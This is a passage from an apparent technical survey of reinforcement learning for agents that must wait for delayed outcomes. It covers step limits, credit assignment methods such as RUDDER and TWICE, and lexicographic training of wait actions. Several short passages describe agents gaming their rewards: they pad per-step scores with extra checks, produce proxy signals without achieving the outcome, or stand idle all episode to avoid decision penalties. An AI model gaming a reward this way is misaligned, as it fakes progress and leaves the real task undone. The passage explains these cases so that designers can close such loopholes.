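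Many language-model agents train with methods that can't use the second remedy directly. GRPO, for example, compares each run's total reward with the average for a group of runs on the same task. It doesn't estimate the value of individual states, so it has no estimate to add when a limit cuts a run short. A designer can still tell the agent how many steps remain, or let the run continue until the result arrives.

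### How language-model agents respond to limits

Researchers often choose a step limit by trying several and seeing where success levels off. In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 15 steps for each question about figures and tables in scientific papers. Agents succeeded more often with 10 steps than with 5, as far fewer runs hit the limit, but success hardly changed with 15. In *ESI-BENCH*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a limit of 30 steps after testing Gemini 3.1 with limits from 5 to 50 on questions that it had to answer by exploring simulated rooms. Accuracy rose quickly up to 15 steps, was nearly flat after 30 and fell slightly after 40.

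This method can give the wrong answer when results come late. In both sets of tasks, the agent normally sees the result of an action at the next step. If an important result arrived at step 60, a comparison of limits from 5 to 50 could show the same levelling off at 30. The designer would then conclude that longer episodes were useless. To avoid this error, the comparison has to include limits longer than the longest delay.

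Using more of the available steps doesn't necessarily help either. In SceneActBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used 83 percent of its steps and GPT 5.4 at medium effort used 33 percent, but they scored almost the same (48.9 and 48.7). Across eleven model configurations, those that used more of their steps tended to score lower. Zhao and colleagues also used saved stages of the work to calculate scores for limits of 10 to 150 steps, and found gains of 12 to 28 points. Because they calculated these scores afterwards, the results can't show whether agents behave differently under a shorter limit.

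In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to respond to limits on steps, tool calls or tokens. The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn, and the researchers varied the total between episodes. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in AppWorld, where the agent carries out requests by writing Python code over several turns, and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world.

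Even when they could see the budget, the untrained models finished only 37 and 19 percent of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step limit. Training on task success alone helped, but those agents used about the same amount whatever the stated budget was. Agents whose reward also depended on the budget mostly used more steps and tokens when they had more or when the task was harder. The AppWorld agents also coped with limits they had not seen in training.

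Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that take the budget into account. For each, they measured how far its rate of success within the budget fell short of the best reward's rate at the same budget. Four of them show the effect of what happens at the limit:

| At the limit | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The run stops | 7.6 points |
| The run continues but earns nothing | 3.3 points |
| The run continues and earns −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.0 points |
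| The run continues, with a penalty that grows with how often and how far agents exceed the limit | 2.9 points |

Stopping the run was the worst of these, although it saves computing time. Lamb and colleagues argue that if the run continues, the agent can learn from its actions after the limit. Agents given the fixed reward of −1 were generally the most likely to stay within the budget, but they finished fewer tasks. The researchers suggest these agents may hesitate near the limit. Penalizing every step from the beginning did no better than withholding the reward when an agent went over the limit.

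With a budget of 50 steps, none of these rewards covers the repair that finishes at step 60. If the run continues past the limit, the agent sees the result but gets no reward for it. The designer has to raise the limit or exclude the wait from the step count.

In AppWorld, a tight step limit taught agents to do more between looks at the results, which comes close to the complaint about frantic activity. Three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on task success alone made about one, although all the agents' instructions suggested combining calls. Combining calls is efficient in AppWorld, but a server agent with the same habit might place two orders for servers in one step before it reads the load again. It might also write one script that orders servers, sleeps for four minutes and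 reads the load. Both take one step, so the limit gives the agent no reason to prefer the script.

*Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation* (2026) has the clearest example of short episodes teaching agents to rush. Its agents move across a microscope image and mark the tumour. With 20-step training episodes, they learned to select large, coarse blocks, which covered the tumour quickly but left ragged edges. Segmentation improved with longer episodes. Agents with a wider choice of moves did better at 20 steps because they spent less of the episode getting into position, and this advantage shrank as episodes got longer. But the image never changes, so these agents had no reason to wait.

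Shortening an episode doesn't always show that models are good at getting quick results. CEO-Bench cut its simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the models to maximise cash over that period, but every model still ended with less money than it started with. The paper does not report whether the models acted more often.

A direct test of whether step limits discourage patience would keep the delay fixed, vary the length of training episodes and measure how long agents wait. No such test seems to exist yet, so the claim rests on the arithmetic of late rewards and on indirect evidence such as the tumour images. Someone could test it by training copies of one agent on a task with a 40-tick delay, with limits of 30, 60 and 120 ticks. At each limit, one copy would be penalised for waiting per tick and another per decision. If the arithmetic is the whole explanation, only copies that can't reach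 the result within their limit should learn to act early.

### Choosing the limits

For a task with slow results, a designer should limit both the time and the number of decisions. The time limit should be long enough for the last action to take effect. Suppose the server agent may place orders for 30 minutes, and new machines usually take four minutes but sometimes nine. The simulation should run for at least 39 minutes, with no new orders in the last nine. The reward should include the load during those last minutes and the full cost of the machines. Otherwise, the agent can save money by not ordering near the end, or order too much because the reward doesn't count the full cost.

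The decision limit only has to stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. If the designer considers one check a minute reasonable, and a sleep and a check count as separate steps, the limit for 30 minutes is 60 steps. An agent that checks every ten seconds without sleeping would need 180 steps, so it would reach the limit after ten minutes. An agent that sleeps for four minutes at a time would use about 15.

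If time is valuable, the reward should include an explicit penalty for delay. For example, an agent might lose 1 point for each minute a website is overloaded, but lose nothing for an unfinished report until its deadline. A discount factor can't distinguish these cases because it reduces all rewards at the same rate. With explicit penalties, the designer can leave the discount factor at or near 1, provided that episodes have a fixed end and the agent can see the clock. Without any penalty for time, an agent with a generous limit has no reason to stop waiting.

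The agent should see how many steps and how much time it has left, and both limits should vary between episodes. If the step limit is constant, an agent can learn to act at a particular step, as some of Zhang and colleagues' search agents did. The delay should vary independently of the limits so that the agent can't infer one from the other.

Longer episodes use more resources, but waiting in a simulation can use very few. If nothing happens between minute 4 and minute 8, the simulator can skip ahead and advance the agent's clock by four minutes. A real 20-minute job can't be skipped this way. Instead, a designer can record how long past jobs took and how they ended, then replay those records in a simulation, or start some episodes a minute before a job is due to finish.

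## Crediting a decision to wait when the outcome comes late

Credit assignment, or working out which decisions led to an outcome, is harder for a wait than for most actions. Suppose the server agent orders 8 machines, waits four minutes instead of ordering more, and gets its score at the end of a 39-minute episode, after dozens of other decisions. The load looks the same just after the wait as before it, and when it does fall, the order seems to be the cause. The wait saved the cost of machines nobody needed, but the record of the episode doesn't show that saving.

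The credit for a wait therefore depends on a comparison, which theorists call the advantage:

A(s, wait) = Q(s, wait) − V(s).

Q(s, wait) is the total reward the agent can expect if it waits in state s, and V(s) is the average expected reward over all the actions it might take there, weighted by how often it takes each. If waiting leads to a score of 80 and ordering again leads to 60, and the agent does each half the time, V is 70 and the advantage of waiting, Q − V, is +10.

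GRPO gives every token in an episode the same credit, based on the final score. If the agent waits correctly at minute 1 and places a ruinous order at minute 20, training discourages both. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a failure called the "echo trap", which researchers have blamed on this uniform credit. Agents trained on whole-episode scores end up repeating the same tool call with the same settings. A server agent might poll constantly or keep reordering.

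### Two ways of learning from a late reward

Temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for that step a fraction of the way towards its estimate for the next one. Suppose a wait leads to a reward of 1 that arrives 24 steps later, every estimate starts at 0, the fraction is 0.1, and the agent takes the same path every time. In the first episode, only the last step's estimate changes, rising to 0.1. In the second, the estimate for the second-to-last step rises to 0.01. The estimate for the wait first changes in the 25th episode, by 0.1²⁵, and takes 247 episodes in total to reach half its true value.

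The other method, Monte Carlo learning, compares the average total reward of episodes in which the agent waited with that of episodes in which it didn't. The late reward counts towards the wait immediately, but so does every other reward in the episode. Suppose waiting improves the score by 1 point on average, and each later step adds or subtracts 1 point at random. For the difference between the two averages to be twice its standard error, the learner needs 8 episodes of each choice for every step of delay.

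| Steps of delay | First change in the wait's estimate, passing value back | Episodes to reach half the true value | Episodes of each choice, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 | 47 | 32 |
| 24 | 10⁻²⁵ | 247 | 192 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 1,007 | 800 |

In this example, both methods slow down roughly in proportion to the delay. Passing value back can be much slower when the agent's path varies, because value moves back only through situations the agent meets again. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue that the number of updates then grows exponentially with the delay. They also show that noise in one late reward can affect the estimates for a great many earlier states.

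A common compromise, called eligibility traces, sends part of each reward directly back to earlier steps, with a smaller share for steps further back. At a typical setting, the share is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back, so a decision 24 steps before the reward gets 8 percent and one 100 steps before it gets 0.003 percent.

A designer can also reduce the number of updates it takes to credit a decision to wait with a late reward. When a wait of fixed length ends, the algorithm of Watson and colleagues adds up the reward collected during it and updates the value of the wait once, rather than at every step. A reward that arrives after 24 ticks of waiting is then only one decision away. This doesn't help if the agent makes many other decisions before the outcome.

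### Moving the reward back to the decision

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves a late reward to the steps that made it likely:

1. Collect finished episodes with their final scores.
2. Train a neural network with a memory to predict the final score at every step, from what has happened so far.
3. Give each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. Add a correction at the end so that the rewards sum to the actual score.

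In the server example, the network might make these predictions:

| Step | Predicted final score | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders 8 servers | 70 | 70 |
| Agent waits | 80 | 10 |
| Load falls | 80 | 0 |
| Episode ends with a score of 82 | | 2 |

If the agent had ordered again instead of waiting, the prediction would have dropped to 60, for a reward of −10. Once the agent has learned to wait every time, the network predicts 80 right after the first order. Waiting then earns 0 and ordering again earns −20. Waiting still earns 20 more than ordering again, so a reward of zero doesn't mean that waiting was useless.

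Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change even if the network's predictions are poor. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is zero at every step, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards. This assumes a discount factor of 1.

The network may still credit the wrong step. The falling load predicts a good score by itself, so the network can learn to rely on it and ignore the earlier decision that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by feeding the network the differences between successive steps. After a wait, however, the load may not have changed, so the network can detect the wait only if the record lists it as an action.

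They tested RUDDER on small tasks with adjustable delays. In one, only the first action matters, and the reward at the end also includes large random amounts unrelated to it. These are the average numbers of episodes each method needed to learn the right action:

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Averaging whole episodes | Passing value back, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
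| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depended on the delay. The other methods' learning times grew only somewhat faster than the delay over the range of delays tested, although the paper describes RUDDER's advantage as exponential.

Another task is more like a worthwhile wait. The right pair of opening moves loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. With episodes of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes, while passing value back with traces needed about 187,000. The agent did not have to choose between waiting and acting in either task.

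The results on Atari video games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm sped up learning in 32 of 52 games and improved final scores in 29. It helped most in games with long delays. The researchers warn that the network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and can create false rewards. To make a comparison, the network also needs some episodes in which the agent waited.

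*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method that divides an episode's score equally among all its steps, so a good wait gets as much credit as a needless order in that episode.

### Comparing a wait with acting from the same state

In a simulator, the designer can measure the advantage of a wait directly by saving the state, running the rest of the episode once with the wait and once with another order, and comparing the scores. But traffic may differ between the two runs, and that difference could easily hide the effect of the decision.

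Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove much of this noise in *Same Luck, Different Choice*. Their method, TWICE, changes one decision of a language-model agent, then generates its later words with the same random numbers as in the original run. If the two runs' scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 1 − ρ times what it would be with independent random numbers. At a correlation of 0.95, a 24-step delay would need about 10 comparisons instead of 192.

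On question answering with up to four searches, TWICE raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average share of exactly correct answers to 42.7 percent, from 37.4 percent with GRPO. TWICE used 1.7 times GRPO's usual computation, but GRPO reached only 38.1 percent even with twice the usual amount. A similar method with independent instead of shared randomness reached 40.3 percent. Sharing the randomness also reduced how often a decision got credit with the wrong sign, from 21.7 to 6.9 percent.

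None of these decisions was a wait, and no time passed between searches. For the server agent, the simulator would also have to replay the same traffic in each run, timed by the clock instead of the number of decisions. Otherwise, a run with one long wait would have different traffic from a run with many short checks.

Even a perfectly measured comparison can make waiting look bad, because its value depends on what the agent does next. In the discount email example, sending immediately gains 20 on average, and waiting three days for the answer gains 45. Suppose the agent reconsiders every day and waits with probability w each time. If it waits on the first day, it can expect

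15 − 5w + 35w².

If the agent has a probability w = 0.1 of continuing to wait on each later day, waiting on the first day is worth 14.85 on average, which is less than sending the email immediately. The agent usually incurs the penalty for a day of delay and then sends the email anyway, so training will teach it to wait even less. Waiting on the first day is better than sending immediately only when w is above about 0.46. By contrast, a single action that waits all three days is worth 45 from the start of training. An agent with a strong bias toward acting may therefore need long waits as single actions to learn that waiting helps.

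Many real environments can't be reset to an earlier state, so some methods compare similar moments from different episodes. These comparisons can mislead when the log omits information that influenced the decision. Suppose human operators waited whenever they saw machines starting properly and reordered whenever they saw that the machines had failed. If the log omits what they saw and every episode ended well, it doesn't show what the other choice would have led to. Zhang proves that in such a case it can be impossible to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

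### Using early signals

A designer can also give the agent credit before the final outcome, using a signal that predicts it. One method in Zhang's survey, IGPO, credits each turn with

log P(success after the turn) − log P(success before it),

where a model estimates the probabilities. If a load reading raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the turn that produced it earns about 0.41. This can suit waiting, since the point of a wait is often to get information. But if the agent sleeps in one turn and reads the load in the next, the reading gets all the credit. Combining the sleep and the reading in one turn avoids this.

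Another method, SPA-RL, trains a small network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and credits each step with the increase in that estimate. If the estimate depends only on visible changes, waiting gets no credit until a change appears.

The agent may also learn to produce the signal without achieving the outcome. If the server agent earns points when the load falls within ten minutes, ordering 32 machines earns as many points as ordering 8. The signal should also depend on how many machines are on order.

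Adding up a score for every step creates another loophole. If a scorer awards 0.1 for each sensible-looking check and 1 for finishing the job, an agent that checks 24 times earns 2.4 for the checks alone. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values a step by the lowest score from that point on, so extra checks can't raise the total. But if the scorer gives waits low marks because nothing happens, one wait lowers the value of every earlier step. Crediting steps only for increases in estimated progress also closes the loophole, because a false increase has to reverse before the end, when the estimate must match the real outcome.

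### How far research on language-model agents tests waiting

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026. It lists six kinds of agent action, including planning, choosing tools and recovering from errors, but not waiting. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, in tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or finding objects in a text-based house. These environments usually stay still until the agent acts, so although the final score comes late, waiting for it would achieve nothing. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, only 10 reported repeated training runs, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

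Newer methods try to credit individual turns with less computation. *TRACE* (2026) does this without training a separate value estimator, rerunning episodes or finding repeated states. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes HCAPO, in which a language model reviews each step after the outcome is known. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome isn't enough to tell a good decision from a lucky one. A reviewer could also easily overlook a wait that prevented harm, because the harm never happened.

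Another method, CARL, reduces computation by training only on decisions where the agent was unsure what to do. It matched full training with 72 percent fewer updates. But an agent with a strong bias toward acting is rarely unsure. If it reorders 99 times out of 100, CARL might skip the decision that needs correcting.

### When feedback on whole episodes is late

In the cases so far, the learner had the final score before its next update. If the score includes the monthly bill, the agent may run hundreds more episodes before the first score arrives. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study this situation. The agent sees the current state as it acts, but the learner receives the record of each episode only after a random delay.

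They compare two ways of using the records. Active updating changes the policy whenever a record arrives. Lazy updating waits until the number of observations of some action in some state has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/α since the last change. With α = 1 the count has to double, and with α = 100 it has to grow by 1 percent. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the regret of lazy updating is at most

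(1 + 1/α) × regret without delay + H²SA × (average delay) / ln(1 + 1/α),

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and the delay is measured in episodes. For both methods, the cost added by the delay stops growing with the number of episodes, much as it does for bandits with random payoffs.

Howson and colleagues tested both methods on a chain of up to 30 states, with a reward only at the far end and average delays of up to 500 episodes. Active updating did best, and lazy updating came close when α was large. A larger α made delays less harmful in the experiments, although according to the formula it should make them more harmful. Lazy updating with α = 1 was the least sensitive to how the delays were distributed, perhaps because most records arrived between one update and the next.

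These results don't cover an agent that sees its surroundings after a delay during an episode. Chen, Bai and colleagues treat that as a separate, harder problem in *Efficient RL with Impaired Observability*. They prove that an agent can still learn efficiently from experience, although calculating the best policy can require an enormous amount of computing.

Howson and colleagues also assume that an episode's delay doesn't depend on what happens in it. Training an agent to wait can break this assumption, because episodes in which it waits take longer. Suppose the agent acts hastily in 50 episodes, which finish after 5 minutes, and waits in another 50, which finish after 20. A learner that updates after 10 minutes has results only from the hasty episodes and will reinforce the best of them. To compare acting hastily with waiting, the learner should update only after both groups have finished.

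## Training a waiting policy with reinforcement learning

Watson and colleagues make each long wait a single action, so an agent can't end it early. Training teaches the agent where to wait and which length to choose, with as little loss of task performance as possible.

### Waits of chosen length

The designer picks one of the environment's ordinary actions as the wait action and lists the durations it can have. In the simulated kitchen, waiting means standing still for 5 or 15 steps. In the video game Pong, it means leaving the paddle where it is for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps.

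The agent observes nothing during a wait from the list. It can also wait for a single step, as with any other action. Unlike the wait agent of Walsh and colleagues, which pauses for the full delay after every action, this agent has to learn when to wait.

The objective has two parts. J⁰ is the total task reward, and J¹ is the negative of the number of decisions the agent makes. The policy with the higher J⁰ is better, and if two policies have equal J⁰, the one with the higher J¹, meaning fewer decisions, is better. This is called a lexicographic ranking.

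In six of the seven tasks the reward is −1 per step, so the agent should finish in as few steps as possible and, among equally fast plans, choose the one with the fewest decisions. A plan with 33 steps and 25 decisions is better than one with 33 steps and 33 decisions, and also better than one with 37 steps and 23 decisions.

Every action counts as one decision, including a wait of any length. This discourages pointless actions and leads the agent to prefer one long wait to several short ones.

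### One pass of the learning algorithm

The agent keeps two tables of estimates, each with a row for every state and a column for every choice, including the waits on the list. The task table holds the task reward the agent expects from that point on. The decision table holds the number of decisions it expects to make, as a negative number.

Suppose the agent is standing at the pot with a dish in its hand. The soup needs 10 more steps, and serving it afterwards takes 4. With fully accurate estimates, the two tables would contain these values:

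| Choice | Task table | Decision table |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 step | −14 | −10 |
| Wait 5 steps | −14 | −6 |
| Wait 15 steps | −19 | −5 |

The agent looks up the best value in the task table, −14, and keeps every choice within a small tolerance of it (0.001 in the household tasks). This rules out the 15-step wait, which would leave the finished soup standing for 5 steps. The agent then takes the remaining choice with the best value in the decision table, which is to wait 5 steps.

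Training repeats the following pass:

1. With a probability of 95 percent, make the choice just described. Otherwise, pick any choice at random, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives.
2. Carry out the choice. For a wait, let the environment run for its full length and add up the reward.
3. Move the choice's value in the task table a tenth of the way towards the reward just collected plus the best task value in the new state.
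4. Move its value in the decision table a tenth of the way towards −1 plus the decision value of whatever the agent would now choose in the new state.

Early in training, the task table might contain −12 for the 5-step wait. The agent waits, receives a reward of −5 and arrives in a state whose best task value is −9. The target is −14, so the value moves from −12 to −12.2. If the decision table contains −8 for the same wait and the agent's choice in the new state has a decision value of −5, the target is −6 and the value moves to −7.8.

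Step 4 doesn't use the best decision value in the new state, because that value may come from a plan that's too slow. The plan with the fewest decisions is often to stand still until the episode ends.

The tolerance allows for errors in the estimates. If the task table contained −14.002 for the 1-step wait and −14.0025 for the 5-step wait, an agent without a tolerance would reject the longer wait because of an estimation error. A tolerance that is too large lets the agent wait too long. With a tolerance of 5, the agent would accept the 15-step wait and serve the soup late.

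Watson and colleagues adapted this method from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which proved that it finds the best ranked policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, and a designer usually can't know that difference before training. No tolerance meets this condition when two actions have exactly the same value, as the two shorter waits do when waiting carries no penalty. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover that case, although the method worked there in practice.

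Skalse and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee that, for any tolerance τ, the loss in the first reward is in the long run at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001, this limit is 0.1. Watson and colleagues don't discount, so the guarantee doesn't help them. But every plan takes their soup agent a whole number of steps, so with accurate estimates, a tolerance of 0.001 can't make it take even one extra step.

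### What the agents learned

Watson and colleagues tested the method on four household tasks and three standard control problems. The control problems have too many states to store their values in a table, so neural networks estimate the values. The results below are averages over ten training runs. An agent with ordinary training makes one decision per step. The last column shows results for agents that add waits to an existing policy.

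| Task | Ordinary training: steps | Ranked method: steps / decisions | Waits added to an existing policy: steps / decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (cooks for 18 steps) | 33 | 33 / 25 | 53 / 39 |
| Slow soup (36 steps) | 51 | 51 / 34 | 71 / 40 |
| Two soups | 69 | 69 / 64 | 109 / 81 |
| Coffee | 45 | 46 / 45 | 54 / 36 |
| Pong | 94 | 94 / 47 | 94 / 30 |
| Mountain Car | 103 | 104 / 98 | 102 / 96 |
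| Pole balancing (longer is better) | 200 | 200 / 100 | 200 / 55 |

In the soup task, the trained agent fetches a dish while the soup cooks and then waits twice for 5 steps. This takes 33 steps, while every plan with a 15-step wait takes at least 37, because the agent stands idle when it could be fetching the dish.

The task with two soups leaves less idle time, probably because the agent can gather ingredients for the second soup while the first one cooks. In the coffee task, the machine heats for 8 steps and brews for 18, and the agent has to collect cream and sugar. The agent learned to fetch the sugar during the brewing, which left almost no idle time. After 10 million training steps, none of the agents had found the fastest plan, which takes 41 steps.

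Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task described earlier, tests whether the agent waits too much. Even short waits slow the car down, and the agent rarely chose them.

### Adding waits to an existing policy

Many designers already have a policy that performs the task but never waits. For this case, Watson and colleagues train a waiting wrapper, a second policy that either lets the existing one act or waits. The wrapper has fewer choices to learn about than an agent trained from scratch. In Pong, it reached its final performance after about 250,000 training steps, not counting those used to train the existing policy, while an agent trained from scratch took over 600,000. The wrapper also learned faster in the other tasks except Mountain Car.

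The wrappers for Pong and pole balancing waited well over half of the time, with almost no loss of performance. The policies inside them had learned without waits, so much of their activity had been unnecessary.

A wrapper can't change the order of the work. In the household tasks, Watson and colleagues wrapped simple handwritten policies, including one that stands idle while the soup cooks. The wrapper turned this time into a single 15-step wait, but the soup still took 53 steps. An agent with a longer wait can have a worse plan, so the length of waits isn't a good measure of skill.

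An agent can use idle time if it has something else to do. The handwritten coffee policy takes 54 steps, and its wrapper learned one 5-step and one 15-step wait. Watson and colleagues then used a simple scheduler to find the longest errand that would fit into each wait the wrapper chose. Fetching the sugar fitted into the 15-step wait, which cut the whole task to 45 steps. Fetching the cream took too long for the 5-step wait.

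This relied on handwritten errands that bring the agent back to where it started, and on knowing exactly how long each one takes. The errand also mustn't disturb the main task. For example, an agent managing servers could write a report during the four minutes its new machines take to start, but moving traffic between machines would change the reading it is waiting for.

### Putting a price on decisions

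A simpler method combines both parts of the objective in a single reward by charging each decision a price. If the price is λ, the agent tries to minimize

steps + λ × decisions.

An ordinary learning algorithm with one table can do this, but the designer has to choose λ. The choice matters a great deal, as the total cost of three plans for the soup task shows:

| Plan | Steps | Decisions | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 20 |
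|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the dish, then wait 5 steps twice | 33 | 25 | 58 | 158 | 533 |
| Wait 15 steps once | 37 | 23 | 60 | 152 | 497 |
| Stand still until the episode ends | 200 | 14 | 214 | 270 | 480 |

The best plan changes at a penalty of 2 and again at about 18, and Watson and colleagues' results fit this. All ten agents used the fastest plan at penalties from 0.01 to 1 and the 15-step wait at penalties from 5 to 15. At 20, the average was 102 steps, which implies that six agents served the soup after 37 steps and four stood still for all 200. The four idle agents were the successful ones as measured by the reward they received in training.

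A penalty per decision that works in one task can be too high for another. In the task with two soups, agents with a penalty of 1 needed about 72 steps and 57 decisions, but every agent with a penalty of 5 stood still. Standing still takes 128 more steps but 43 fewer decisions, so it earns more reward when the penalty is above about 3. In Pong, agents with a penalty of 20 still scored as quickly as those without one.

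The step limit also affects the result. If the soup episode could last 400 steps, standing still would take 27 decisions, more than either way of cooking, so no penalty per decision would make standing still worthwhile.

When an agent earns points for keeping going, too high a penalty makes it give up early. In the pole-balancing task, the agent gains 1 point per step. With a penalty of 15, it made two or three decisions and let the pole fall after about 42 of the 200 steps.

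A penalty on each decision has no effect if it is too small. In the coffee task, agents made an average of 44.7 decisions without a penalty, 44.5 with a penalty of 0.01 points and 45.1 with a penalty of 0.1. At 0.01, making four fewer decisions gains only 0.04 points, which errors in the estimates can easily hide. At 0.5, the average fell to 41 decisions, with almost no change in the number of steps.

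Ranking the objectives avoids the search for a weight. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents another method for ranked objectives, also criticizes weighted sums in general for needing expert knowledge and a lot of tuning. In the soup task, any weight between 0 and 2 gives the same best plan as the ranking, but not every problem has such a weight. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which no single reward can express a strict ranking.

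But a ranking doesn't allow even one extra step in exchange for fewer decisions, including when most people would accept the trade. In the slow-soup task, the ranked method took 51 steps and about 34 decisions, while a decision penalty of 5 led to 52 steps and 24 decisions.

The ranked method also didn't always find the harmless waits. In Pong, it made 47 decisions per episode, compared with 23 under a penalty of 2, for the same number of steps. In pole balancing, it made 100, compared with 65 under a penalty of 1. Watson and colleagues conclude that their method does about as well as the best penalty without any tuning, which is true of the single-soup task but not of these two. Neural networks make larger errors than tables, so the tolerance may have ruled out some harmless waits.

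A designer who knows what a decision costs has little to tune. Each check by a language-model agent uses tokens that have a dollar price, and an overloaded website loses sales that the company can estimate. Expressing both in dollars gives the right trade-off directly. A ranking is more useful when nobody can say what a check costs, or when no saving in checks could justify a worse result.

### Earlier methods

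The penalty on decisions comes from work on options, which are behaviors lasting several steps, such as "go to the door". Each option has its own policy and a rule for when to end. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem that, without a penalty, training shortens options until each lasts a single step. The agent loses nothing by ending an option, since it can always choose the same one again.

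They charged the agent a "deliberation cost", η, for ending an option. Training then makes an option last longer when

(value of continuing) − (value of choosing again) + η > 0.

The agent ends its current option only if choosing again is better by more than η. In the video game Amidar, where a character moves through a grid of paths, agents trained with this margin mostly ended their options at intersections, where they could choose a direction.

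The best cost varied by game. In Hero, the score rose from 2,625 without a cost to 20,100 at η = 0.02, then fell to 13,490 at 0.03. Harb and colleagues note that the effect of η depends on its size relative to the game's rewards, so games with many high rewards need a higher cost.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) varies the cost with the situation. The cost is the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. Another recent method adjusts the cost according to how long options last. In a grid of four rooms, agents trained with that method kept each option for 27 steps on average but took 69 steps to reach the goal, while agents trained with the value-based cost kept each option for 3 steps and reached the goal in 19.

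Ammoura and colleagues also moved the goal in a game where a ball rolls around obstacles. In the first ten episodes afterwards, their agents reached the new goal 52 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for agents with a fixed cost. Results varied widely between runs. The method depends on accurate value estimates, because an agent that overestimates the value of its current option will keep it.

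Other work gave agents longer actions to speed up learning. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) has the agent choose an action and then how many steps to repeat it for. The agent still observes every step during training, so repeating an action for ten steps gives it 55 examples to learn from, counting ten single steps, nine two-step repeats, eight three-step repeats and so on. In a small grid with a cliff, the agent learned to reach the goal reliably about 12 times faster than with ordinary training.

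However, its reward does not favor fewer decisions. After about 6,000 episodes in the cliff grid, the number of decisions started to rise again because several wait lengths had become equally good and the program chose among them at random. The decision table of Watson and colleagues would break such ties in favor of the longer wait.

TempoRL also shows that an agent can decide less often without waiting. In Mountain Car, its agent needed about 50 decisions per episode, a third as many as an ordinarily trained agent, because it could repeat a push on the engine. Watson and colleagues' agent made 98 because doing nothing was the only action it could repeat. A server agent that repeated "order 8 servers" four times would also make fewer decisions, but it would produce the result described earlier.

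Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Timing as an Action*, return to a price for each decision, but their agent gets no information at all between decisions. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a treatment and sets a date for the next appointment. The agent picks an action and a number of steps k, and later receives only the new state and the total

−C + r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1),

where C is the price of the appointment and each r is the reward for one step. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) uses the same kind of price for systems that run continuously.

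Zhou and colleagues have the agent learn what happens in a single time step and calculate from that what happens over longer waits. If a server has a 10 percent chance of failing in any minute, for example, it has a 0.9⁴ = 66 percent chance of still running after four minutes. Learning the outcomes of each waiting time separately would take a lot of data. With ten possible waiting times, the agent would have ten times as many probabilities to learn.

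In a simulated disease with a penalty of 5 per appointment, agents that used this calculation earned an average of 426 points after 200 episodes, while agents that learned each waiting time separately, without a model of the disease, earned 347. The first group often waited the full ten steps between appointments, and the second chose much shorter gaps. An agent that chooses short waits may therefore do so only because it has too little experience of long ones.

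An agent can also learn to choose long waits without learning when they are appropriate. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to choose both a move and its duration in the game Street Fighter II. The agents mostly chose long durations, regardless of their character's health or the opponent's distance. One such agent won all 100 test games against the character it had trained against, but so did agents that made a decision at fixed intervals of 16 or 60 frames. Nguyen and colleagues found that the scripted opponent couldn't handle repeated use of the same move. Most of the agents did badly against characters they hadn't faced in training.

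### Waiting without a countdown

The soup and coffee agents can always see how much time is left, and Watson and colleagues expect the method to fail without this information. If the agent couldn't tell a soup that has just started cooking from one that is almost ready, it would have to choose the same wait for both.

Long waits also don't improve outcomes in these tasks. Agents without them cook the soup in the same 33 steps by standing still one step at a time when necessary. The long waits only save effort, whereas the server agent waits for information. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent can learn to delay an action until it has the information it needs.

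Decisions take no time in these simulations either. If they did, an agent that made fewer decisions might also finish sooner. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the environment keeps changing while the agent deliberates.

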